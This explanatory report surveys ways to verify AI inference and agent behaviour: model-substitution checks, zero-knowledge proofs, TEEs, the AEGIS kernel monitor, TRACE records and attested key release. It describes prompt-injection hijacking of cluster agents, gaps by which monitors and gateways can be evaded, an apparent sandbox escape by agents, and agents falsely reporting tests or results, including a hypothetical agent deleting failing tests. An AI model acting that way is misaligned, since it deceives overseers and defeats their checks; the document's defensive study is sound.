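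Sun and colleagues tested five models of 13 to 70 billion parameters against six substitutes of at most 7 billion. The check wrongly rejected 3.0% to 4.4% of honest queries, accepted fewer than 3% of substituted ones, and took less than a hundredth of a second. They calculate that 30 queries make errors extremely rare, which holds if the provider substitutes the model every time. A provider that substitutes it 10% of the time is harder to catch. At the average error rates, 30 queries would produce about 4 rejections, compared with 1 for an honest provider. The difference becomes clear with 200 queries, which would produce about 26 rejections compared with 7.

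A provider could also train a converter that makes a small model's hidden states resemble the large model's. The attack began to work reliably after several hundred queries under one secret, so the platform has to change the secret every 400 to 600 queries.

SVIP's most serious gap may be that it checks the hidden states only for the prompt, not the reply. As the protocol is described, a provider could run the large model over the prompt once, return a valid z, and have a small model write the answer. Running the same check over the reply would presumably make this harder. The published error rates also come from tests with much smaller substitute models. A compressed copy of the right model would probably be harder to detect, because its hidden states would be closer to the original's.

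A zero-knowledge proof would leave much less room for this. The AI company publishes a commitment to its weights, θ, and attaches to each reply a proof that the reply y is the result of running the model with those weights on the prompt x:

y = f_θ(x)

The weights stay secret, so the method could work for closed models, but the obstacle is the computation it requires. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 system, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds to produce one proof for a 13-billion-parameter model and about 4 seconds to check it. Allen and colleagues report that newer systems such as DeepProve are making such proofs more practical, but as of August 2026 they still call the technology early-stage. These systems usually replace the model's ordinary arithmetic with a rounded version that is easier to prove, so the proven model can give different answers from the one that testers evaluated. The commitment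 shows only that the same weights produced every answer, so someone still has to establish that those weights belong to the approved model.

Running the model in a TEE that measures its weights adds far less overhead. When Cai and colleagues served an 8-billion-parameter model this way on an H100, it lost about 15% of its speed with one request at a time and 3% with 64 at once. They consider this the strongest available protection against substitution. A host could include the attestation in a VET trace, next to the web proof, but only the company that runs the model can produce that attestation.

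## A research cluster that watches what its agents do

Proof that the approved model answered does not help if the model follows instructions from someone other than its user. This danger is greater on a research cluster, a large computer that many scientists share, because agents there read a lot of material that other people wrote and act with their users' full permissions.

Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, measured activity on a Harvard cluster from 7 July to 1 August 2026. People who ran coding agents made up 19.5% of the users but accounted for 55.8% of the jobs. Agents worked under their users' accounts, so the researchers identified agents' commands by tracing each process back to the program that had started it. About 58% of agent users had copied or installed code from outside the cluster, while only 15.6% had run a web search.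 A planted instruction is therefore more likely to reach an agent in a setup script or a README file than in a search result.

### Valid credentials and a misled agent

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, call an agent in this position a "hijacked authorized agent". It logs in with genuine credentials, and the file system lets it open everything its user can, including data from unrelated projects. It can send data out inside its requests to the model's provider. The cluster has to allow these requests, and network monitors cannot read them because they are encrypted.

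Code measurements also pass, as they did for prompt injection in Nguyen and Husain's simulation, because the attacker has changed only what the agent reads.

AEGIS, the system that Li and colleagues built, instead compares the agent's actions with what its task requires. They call this behavioural attestation.

### A profile of permitted actions

Each agent gets a constraint profile, which sets limits in five areas. If the software company ran its coding agent on such a cluster, the profile might contain these rules:

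| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Files | May change the billing code, may only read the tests, may not open other projects |
| Network | May contact the model's API and the company's code server, and send at most 20 MB |
| Tools | May run the compiler and the test program |
| Execution | May run for two hours on one machine |
| Data flow | May not exchange data with other agents |

A user can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model infer it from a description of the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in Slurm, the program that queues and starts jobs on the cluster. This prevents an attacker from substituting a more permissive profile.

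In the IETF's terms, the profile supplies the reference values. A reference value for a model file is usually a single digest, but a profile allows any action within its limits. The verifier can therefore check an agent without predicting its next step, as long as the actions the task would not require were known in advance.

This is hard to know for a coding agent. Many agents install code from outside, so a usable profile has to allow the sites that host it, even though planted instructions can arrive from the same sites. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS is only as good as its profiles, because an action that a profile fails to cover does not count as a violation. They recommend that a person review the profiles wherever security matters most. That review seems especially important when a language model wrote the profile, since the model may have misunderstood the task.

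### Evidence from the operating system

An ordinary program must go through the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network. Each such request is a system call. AEGIS attaches probes to six system calls using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. The probes record which files the agent opens, which addresses it contacts and which programs it starts, and count the bytes it reads, writes and sends.

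*Agent-Warden* (2026), which presents another kernel-level monitor, points out that an application's trace may omit what generated scripts and child processes do. If the coding agent writes a script and runs it, the harness may log only a single command, but the kernel handles every request the script makes to open a file.

AEGIS turns these records into a verdict as follows:

1. Every second, a collector on the agent's machine assembles a bundle with the access log, the byte counts and a hash of the process's state, and signs it.
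2. The collector sends the bundle to a central verifier. The verifier also issues random challenges, so that a machine cannot delay its reports unnoticed.
3. The verifier compares the bundle with the profile. It also looks for files that one agent wrote and another read soon afterwards, because two misled agents could pass data between them while each seemed to behave normally.
4. The verifier finds the agent compliant or reports a violation. For a minor violation, AEGIS limits the job's processor time and memory. For a moderate one, it removes access to shared files. A severe violation suspends the job, and a critical one ends it and cancels the agent's credentials.

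The verifier records its decisions in a hash chain, so later changes to them are detectable.

### Twelve live attacks and a larger simulation

Li and colleagues tested the working system on one 256-core server with four classes of attack. In three of them, the misleading instructions came from shared project files, another user's job on the same machine, or a compromised tool. In the fourth, several agents cooperated to move data. The researchers ran each attack three times, and AEGIS detected all 12 attempts, with a median delay of about 500 milliseconds.

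That delay comes mostly from the test design. They started each attack halfway through a reporting interval, so the next bundle was always half an interval away. The verifier itself added less than a third of a millisecond. An attack that began just after a bundle was sent would go unnoticed for almost a second.

| Reporting interval | Detection delay | Processor time used by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
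| 0.1 s | 0.05 s | 0.439% |
| 1 s | 0.5 s | 0.039% |
| 10 s | 5 s | 0.0039% |

Detecting an attack in half a second may be too late to prevent theft. The attacks sent out a median of 50 to 519 bytes before detection, depending on the class. In three of the four classes, the median equaled the total stolen in a simulated version of the same attack, so the theft was probably complete before the verifier detected it. Fifty bytes is enough for a password, and a connection of one gigabit per second can carry about 60 megabytes in half a second. Li and colleagues did not report how long AEGIS took to suspend or end a job after detecting an attack. They acknowledge that it responds only after the first harmful act and suggest that some resources may need a check that blocks the action beforehand.

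The remaining security results come from a simulation with fixed sequences of actions. AEGIS raised no alerts on 42 legitimate actions in six workflows, including some that came close to the profile's limits. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Agents on the Harvard cluster issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, and an agent working at that pace would issue 42 commands in about 12 minutes. If AEGIS wrongly flagged 1% of actions, it would still have about a 66% chance of raising no alerts in 42 actions, yet the same agent would set off about two false alarms an hour. Since an alert can suspend or end a job, that rate would matter to the scientists who use the cluster.

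The simulation also tested what each part of AEGIS contributed. With every part switched on, AEGIS detected all four attacks. Removing any one of four specialised checks reduced detection to 75%: limits on data volume, detection of sensitive files, comparison between agents, or recognition of known injection text. A policy that only listed permitted file paths detected none.

The 75% is three attacks out of four, because removing a check let through only the attack it was meant to catch. The test therefore shows that every check was useful, but gives little evidence of how AEGIS would handle an attack that no check was designed for. The check for injection text is off by default, so the default settings would have caught three of the four simulated attacks. This check matches known patterns, an approach that Li and colleagues criticise in other defences because attackers can reword their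 text. The checks overlapped more on the live server, where AEGIS caught the compromised tool through the sensitive files the agent opened and the data it sent.

Three simpler defences (network monitoring, file auditing and a strict sandbox) each caught two of the four simulated attacks. Analysing each agent separately caught none. Li and colleagues built these versions themselves, so specialised commercial products might do better.

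In worst-case tests that only opened or read files, the probes slowed opening by 24% and reading by 28%. In more realistic simulated workloads with ten agents, the slowdown ranged from 0.33% for jobs that mostly calculate to 3.87% for jobs that mostly read and write.

### Whether this is attestation of behaviour

Li and colleagues overstate the novelty of behavioural attestation when they call it "a fundamentally new concept". Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) had already argued in *Semantic Remote Attestation* that a signed hash certifies which program is running, but the other party wants to know how the program behaves. They proposed running the program inside a trusted virtual machine, a layer like the one that runs Java programs. The virtual machine would control what the program does, observe it and attest to particular properties.

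The prototype checked a file-sharing program. A remote computer sent a small checker to the virtual machine, which used it to inspect the program's outgoing messages. When the program announced that it had a file, the checker confirmed that the file existed. This directly tested a program's statement about itself and added no measurable delay. The virtual machine and the software beneath it still needed ordinary attestation by signed hashes. The prototype had no trusted hardware, so its chain of signatures started at the operating system.

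AEGIS uses the kernel to observe agents, and adds a profile tied to each job, a comparison between agents and a link to the scheduler. Its evidence comes from outside the agent, so it improves on self-reports and on records written by the agent's own runtime. As long as the agent cannot gain control of the kernel, AEGIS also meets one of the conditions in RFC 9334, that the part being examined must be unable to give false information to the part that measures it.

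AEGIS assumes that the kernel, the collector and the scheduler are uncompromised, but does nothing to prove it. An administrator, or an intruder with the same powers, could switch off the probes and sign bundles that show nothing wrong. The assumption is reasonable for the cluster's own staff, who want to catch misled agents on machines they control. But an outside company that was shown the bundles would have to trust the people running the cluster. A measured boot that covered the kernel and the collector would at least let a TPM quote show that the approved monitor had loaded. AEGIS leaves out this step, but hardware-rooted cloud designs such as Omega begin with it.

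*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (Metere, 2026) describes a cluster system that uses a hardware key. Metere works for Enclawed, which makes the system. A device attached to each machine signs regular status reports, and a supervisor pauses a job's processes when their permission to run lapses. When Metere detached the device from his test machine, the first process ended 293 milliseconds later. The machine's owner cannot copy the key, but Metere acknowledges that the job's account can still stop the supervisor.

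His system also checks each command that would start a job before it runs, and refuses any that it cannot fully interpret. In tests with 16 agents, it blocked all 24 jobs that came from planted instructions and allowed all 108 others. This avoids AEGIS's half-second gap when a job launches, but not for what the job does afterward.

### What system calls show about the 200 tests

If the coding agent ran under AEGIS and reported that all 200 tests had passed, the evidence would bear on each part of its claim differently:

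| Claim | What the evidence could show |
|---|---|
| The approved model ran | The agent contacted the approved address, but not which model answered |
| The approved policy applied | The recorded actions stayed within the profile |
| The agent ran 200 tests | The agent started the test program and opened certain test files |
| Every test passed | How many bytes the program wrote, but not what they said |
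| The agent was looking for faults | Nothing |

If the agent never started the test program, the evidence would show that its report was false. As with Omega's log, it would reveal missing tests only if each test started separately. The probes fire when a system call begins, so they record the request to start the program but not whether it finished successfully.

The profile could help detect tampering, since an attempt to open a test file for writing would violate a read-only rule. But none of the six system calls deletes or renames a file, so a permitted script that removed the failing tests might leave no direct trace.

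System-call evidence would expose some, but not all, of the false claims of full review in OverclaimBench, because searching 100 files for one word opens every file, even if the model receives only a few matching lines. AEGIS does not compare agents' reports with its logs, so someone would have to add that step.

In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) call the underlying problem a "semantic gap", because system calls record actions without their meaning. Their monitor also captures the messages between the agent and its model, links them to the system calls that follow, and uses a second language model to look for actions that don't fit the task. It slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average. A monitor like this could detect that an agent had announced a test run but never started it, though the language model making that judgement can also make mistakes.

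Metere's experiment shows that an agent can follow its rules and still report something false, since every wrong result came from a job that the system had correctly allowed. Each of his 16 agents had to simulate a fluid at an assigned temperature and report the average pressure. In the final run, ten agents reported a result, and only five of those results were within 1% of the value in the agent's own simulation log. One agent reported 2,606 when the log gave 1.395, because it had added up the readings instead of averaging them. In an earlier run with differently worded instructions, 12 agents used the simulation's default temperature, but their results were labelled with the assigned one.

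The agents used a small model with 8 billion parameters, so a stronger one would probably make fewer such errors. But the monitoring would not have caught the errors, however few or many there were. Metere found them by recalculating each pressure from the simulation's output. He advises sites to do the same for any important result, and to run the simulation under an account the agent cannot use. The software company could check the 200 tests in the same way.

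## Attested records for regulated and high-risk use

The people who read the monitoring data on a research cluster usually also run the machines. But a bank's regulator or a rejected grant applicant may see the evidence months after the event and have no reason to trust whoever kept it. Several projects therefore combine evidence from the chip, the software and the platform in one record that an outsider can check.

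TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) has the most industry backing of these. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, developed this record format with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August 2026, OPAQUE contributed the format to the Linux Foundation (2026), which promised to govern it independently of any vendor.

### The fields of a TRACE record

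*TRACE v0.1*, a developer preview from the open-source project AgenTrust in June 2026, specifies the record format and includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments. AgenTrust also publishes TRACE's reference software.

| Field | Content in the sample | Existing standard | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agent's name | SPIFFE | The organisation's identity service |
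| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a hash of the weights | SPDX or CycloneDX | Whoever supplied the hash |
| Runtime | AMD SEV-SNP, with a measurement | RATS and EAT | The chip |
| Policy | A hash of the rules, a version and the mode "enforce" | None | The gateway and the chip |
| Data class | "Confidential" | None | Whoever labelled the data |
| Tool transcript | A hash and a count of three calls | MCP or A2A | The gateway |
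| Build provenance | The build service and a digest | SLSA | The build service |
| Appraisal | "Affirming" | EAR | The verifier |
| Transparency | The address of a log entry | SCITT | The log's operator |

The record also contains the time it was issued and a public key for checking its signature. The gateway is a program between the agent and its tools.

TRACE takes most of its record format from existing specifications. The envelope is the Entity Attestation Token from RFC 9711. SPIFFE gives running programs verifiable names, SLSA describes how a program was built, SCITT covers append-only public logs, and EAR is a format for a verifier's results. SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for listing a product's components. TRACE adds the policy and the data class, and combines everything in one record.

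The gateway signs the whole record, and the chip separately signs a report containing a measurement of what the TEE loaded. The chip's signature therefore directly authenticates only that measurement. The gateway's own entries, such as the count of tool calls, are only as reliable as the measured gateway software.

AgenTrust overstates how much can be checked when it says that each field is independently verifiable without contacting the issuer, because nothing in the record lets a reader check that "confidential" was the right label for the data. The sample also includes a hash of the weights, but a gateway that handles only tool calls cannot hash a model on Anthropic's servers.

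The sample's time of issue decodes to 23 June 2025, a year before the date in its log entry. This is surely a slip in the documentation, but a gateway with a wrong clock could sign a record with the same error, and a verifier should catch it.

### The gateway that writes the record

AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* describes the reference gateway. It works in four steps:

1. Before it accepts any calls, the gateway measures its own code, its configuration and the policy files. On AMD and Intel TEEs, the chip includes this digest in its signed report.
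2. The agent sends each tool call to the gateway instead of to the tool.
3. The gateway compares the call with the policy, then allows it, blocks it or removes part of it. It adds the call and the decision to a hash chain.
4. At the end of the session, the gateway signs a record with the policy hash, the end of the chain and a short entry for each call.

The policy hash does not show whether the gateway enforced the policy, because the same policy files give the same hash in every enforcement mode. In "advisory" mode, which AgenTrust's quick-start example uses, the gateway logs a forbidden call and lets it through. In "silent" mode, it neither logs nor blocks the call. A reader therefore also has to check the record's mode field.

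A reader also needs to check for hardware evidence, because the gateway can run in a software mode that signs records without it. The June documentation, *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, listed software mode as the last automatic fallback when the gateway found no suitable chip. In the later version, the gateway does not start without a suitable chip unless the user has turned on development mode. By default, the gateway treats a hardware report as fresh for 24 hours.

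If the invented coding agent called its test program through this gateway, the record would expose missing tests only if each test was a separate call, as with Omega's log. The entries hold the tool's name, the data class and the decision, but not the result. Siddique, who leads TRACE at OPAQUE, confirms in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (2026) that a record currently covers which tools the agent called, how the policy decided each call and which policy the gateway had loaded. Coverage of the tool's own server is planned for a later phase.

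His company's publicity goes further. In OPAQUE (2026), its chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says that customers can prove what their agents "actually did", but that holds only for calls that pass through the gateway. OPAQUE also cites the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face as a reason to want such records. The attack does show that a written sandbox policy proves little. But agents that had escaped their sandbox would presumably have bypassed a gateway too, and the record would have omitted whatever they did outside it. AgenTrust is testing a separate, experimental sandbox meant to keep agents from bypassing the gateway.

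### Draft claims for agents in mobile networks

A gateway's record covers calls an agent has already made, but a mobile network operator may want evidence before it lets an agent act, because a bad instruction could disrupt service for many people. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes 13 claims that such an agent could present, to cover what RFC 9711 leaves out about AI.

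In one example, an agent writes instructions for configuring network slices, the virtual networks into which an operator divides its equipment. One slice might serve ordinary phones and another machines that need very fast responses. Before the network accepts an instruction, the agent should prove that it runs an approved model, that the model's training data complied with European privacy law, and that the agent is authorized to configure this type of slice.

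Messous and colleagues put the claims in nested tokens because different companies own the layers. The platform's owner signs for the TEE, the agent's operator signs for the agent, and each model's owner can sign for its model. A lead verifier passes each token to a specialist verifier that holds the right keys. If one token fails, the lead verifier must reject them all unless the operator's policy allows an exception. The environment beneath the agent reports the model's hash, so the verifier does not have to rely on the agent's own report.

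A chip can support some of these claims much better than others. A TEE can measure the model file and the input policy, but it cannot tell from the weights that the training data came from Germany and France, or that the developer trained with a particular privacy setting. For those claims, the token shows only who made the statement, unless the developer also attested the training as *Laminator* proposed. The token also shows only who made the claim that the agent keeps no data after a session. Messous and colleagues say they specify measurable claims rather than abstract capabilities, yet one of the 13 claims is a free-text list of capabilities.

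For a model behind another company's API, the draft uses the model's name as a fallback, and the verifier compares that name with an endorsement from the provider. The network operator would then have no measurement of the model that wrote the instruction.

The draft's security considerations section is empty. The draft is an individual submission that no IETF group sponsors, and this version was due to expire on 27 August 2026.

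### Releasing a model's key only to attested software

Attestation can also control whether a model runs. Suppose a hospital wants an agent to search patient records that must not leave its building. The model's developer would have to send the weights to the hospital, which could then copy them. To prevent this, the developer encrypts the weights before sending them. A key service then releases the decryption key only to software that passes attestation, as in Anthropic's research on confidential inference.

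NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes such an arrangement. The developer builds and signs the software image, encrypts the model and sets the conditions for releasing the key. The platform operator sets up the machine and launches the image. To get the key, the machine has to show that it is running the approved image on approved hardware with the approved policy. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the hospital in this example would decide what data may enter the service but never hold the unencrypted weights, and the developer would have no access to the hospital's data stores.

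The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a proposed open format, states the conditions in a document that accompanies the model. Siddique's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (Agentic AI Foundation, September 2026) explains how it works. The model's builder and a custodian both sign a list of approved measurements. The custodian's key service sends a fresh challenge, and the machine answers with attestation evidence that includes a temporary public key. The service then encrypts the model key so that only the matching private key can decrypt it. An intruder who passes on another machine's valid evidence therefore can't decrypt the model key.

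In Siddique's demonstration, the service released a key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The demonstration used invented evidence and a placeholder key, and it loaded no model. The software also passed 91 of the project's own conformance tests, none of which checked the GPU's cryptographic evidence. These results show that the rule works as written, but they are little evidence of how well it would protect real weights.

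Physical attacks such as TEE.fail are a more serious concern, because the customer owns the building and the machine. Siddique acknowledges in his July article that the equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000, which is little compared with what a frontier model's weights would be worth to a thief. Approved software can also leak the weights. The Agentic AI Foundation post points out that attesting a program doesn't remove its export function.

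WCM also requires the machine to renew its authorisation regularly. If the authorisation lapses, the machine must stop serving the model and erase the key. This limits the damage from a stolen machine, but DigiCert, which sells digital certificates, warns in its slides that shutting down a model when a check fails could endanger a patient inside an MRI scanner. The company recommends enforcing attestation at startup and at key release, repeating it between procedures, and defining a safe fallback. A hospital that adopted WCM would need a renewal period longer than any procedure, or a way to finish the procedure without the model.

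### Auditable grant evaluation

The developer in the hospital example hides its model for commercial reasons. A public funding agency may have to hide a model from applicants so that they can't tailor their proposals to it. But the agency also spends public money, and rejected applicants may be entitled to appeal. Bicakci's proposed grant system is meant to keep the model secret while holding the agency accountable.

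The agency first hashes the file as the applicant submitted it. It then strips out hidden text, metadata and other places where an applicant might plant instructions for the model, and hashes the cleaned text. Inside a TEE, the model scores this text against a secret rubric. The TEE assembles the evidence E and signs it to make a bundle B:

E = {H_orig, H_can, H_I, H_O, M, A, τ, O}

B = E ∥ Sign(E)

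H_orig and H_can are the hashes of the original file and the cleaned text. H_I is the hash of everything the model received, including the rubric, and H_O is the hash of its output, O. M is the measurement of the model, rubric, prompt and software, A is the chip's signed report, and τ is a timestamp from an outside authority. The agency stores the bundle in an append-only log. A human panel reads the scores and makes the decision.

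Suppose an applicant suspects that the agency used a different rubric or dropped a chapter. An appeals board can hash the original file and compare the result with H_orig, then repeat the cleaning and compare that result with H_can. It can also compare M with the list of approved hashes that the agency published when it adopted its policy. If everything matches, the model received the applicant's text and the declared rubric, and nobody changed the score afterwards.

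The cleaning step is the weakest part because it happens outside the TEE. If a program removed a chapter during cleaning, the TEE would correctly process the shortened text, and only a board that repeated the cleaning would notice. Bicakci says a report on suspicious content becomes part of the bundle, but his formula leaves it out. As with Imamura's audits, the agency could repeat the scoring and log only the result it preferred, unless the system required it to log every run.

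He sees a conflict of interest if the agency keeps the list of approved hashes, and would prefer that a regulator or another independent body keep it. An applicant also can't judge from a hash whether a secret rubric is fair. Somebody with access would have to read the rubric, and the board could then use the hash to confirm that the agency had applied that version.

### Evidence of use

| Design | What makes the setting high-risk | Evidence combined | Status |
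|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Agents use tools on confidential data | Chip report, measured gateway and policy, log of tool calls | Specification and a preview of the gateway |
| Telecoms claims | A bad instruction can disrupt a network | Separately signed claims for the platform, agent and models | Individual draft |
| Key release | Weights are valuable and the customer's data is sensitive | Processor and GPU evidence, approved software, key service | NVIDIA guide; WCM is a specification with a software demonstration |
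| Grant evaluation | Public money and a right of appeal | TEE, hashes of the model, rubric and proposal, public log | Design without an implementation |

The Linux Foundation says developers downloaded TRACE's library nearly 135,000 times in its first ten weeks, and OPAQUE says the count passed 135,000. Neither figure measures deployment, because PyPI, the public index that distributes the library, counts downloads rather than users, and automated tests often download a library again each time they run. A team running 100 such tests a day would account for 7,000 downloads in ten weeks.

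Neither announcement names an organisation that uses TRACE in production, and the telecoms draft and the grant design do not report any implementation. None of these works documents use in health, finance, defence or critical infrastructure. DigiCert's slides claim "a real deployment" that writes a receipt to a public log, but the step they describe there is setting up a confidential virtual machine, which can be done without a hospital's involvement.

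Other evidence suggests the technology is at an early stage. *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026), slides from the conference where OPAQUE launched TRACE, says that tying an agent's identity to a TEE "doesn't exist at scale". The first TRACE specification listed OPAQUE's own runtime among its supported platforms, but the gateway's June documentation described that component as not yet implemented. By late July, according to Siddique, the project had checked its verifiers against one genuine AMD report from Microsoft's cloud and one genuine Intel quote from Google's. It had not yet done the same for TPMs.

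The project's governance is somewhat unsettled. OPAQUE and the Linux Foundation first said that the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) later learned that both had removed all mention of the coalition from their statements.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Helping to meet legal logging duties is one of the main selling points of attested records. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to technically allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must help identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also support the provider's monitoring after the sale and the monitoring of the system in use.

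The article specifies in detail what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Other articles require providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

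These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reported that an amending law postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and certain safety functions in critical infrastructure. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028.

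The Act's definition of "high-risk" is narrower than the everyday meaning. The coding agent would probably not qualify, and neither would the payments agent in the TRACE sample just because it handles money. Research grants are not clearly among the essential public benefits the Act lists. The telecoms agent might qualify if it were a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. The Act excludes systems used only for military or defence purposes.

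Article 12 does not mention signatures, hash chains or trusted hardware, and it does not require that outsiders be able to verify a log without trusting the company that kept it. Some designers of log formats still say their work addresses the Act's requirements. AgenTrust lists Article 12 among the standards its gateway addresses, and *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a hash-chained log with optional signatures for the same purpose.

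*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) argues that accountability and compliance depend on showing that recorded behaviour truthfully represents actual behaviour. If a company can rewrite its logs after an accident, a regulator cannot rely on them to find the cause, and Article 12 does not achieve its purpose.

This is a good reason for a regulator to prefer attested logs, but it does not make them a legal requirement. Regulators already rely on financial accounts and safety records that companies could falsify, and they use inspections and penalties to deter falsification. A company could plausibly comply with Article 12 by keeping an ordinary, well-protected log.

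A TRACE record also might not be enough by itself, because it consists largely of hashes, counts and short entries. If a company kept the record but deleted the underlying log, an investigator could confirm that the agent made three calls but not what went wrong. For a face-recognition system, the company would still have to store the matching images and the names of the people who checked them.

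### Cost, vendors and inadequate policies

The TRACE announcements give no figures for cost or delay. The price of the server for Jin and colleagues' guardrail suggests that hardware can be expensive for a small operator. For a hospital or a bank, maintenance may cost more than the hardware. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* warns that changing any artifact relevant to the policy can alter the attestation evidence and therefore the decision to release a key. If an administrator installs a security update before someone adds the new measurement to the approved list, the model will not start.

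Attested records also increase dependence on a few companies. AMD and Intel helped develop TRACE and sell chips that it relies on, while Microsoft sells cloud services that can run it. Siddique proposes that the software for producing evidence stay free, and that a commercial authority vouch for the evidence at scale, as happens with website certificates. He concedes that this authority would bring back some of the concentration that an open format is meant to avoid. He also notes that a format tends to change to suit its largest implementer, which for TRACE is currently his own company.

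The most important objection is that the policy may be inadequate, which also applies to Omega's policies and AEGIS's profiles. Siddique states that attestation proves which policy the gateway measured, but not that the policy was the right one. A policy that permits every call still has a valid hash, and a verifier will return "affirming" if that hash is on its approved list.

Suppose the software company forbids its coding agent to edit test files with the file tool but forgets that the agent can also delete them with a shell command. The agent deletes the 60 failing tests, runs the other 140 and reports that every test passed. The gateway's record correctly shows the approved policy in "enforce" mode and an allowed shell command. An auditor would have to read the policy itself to find the fault, and the full log to see what the command did.
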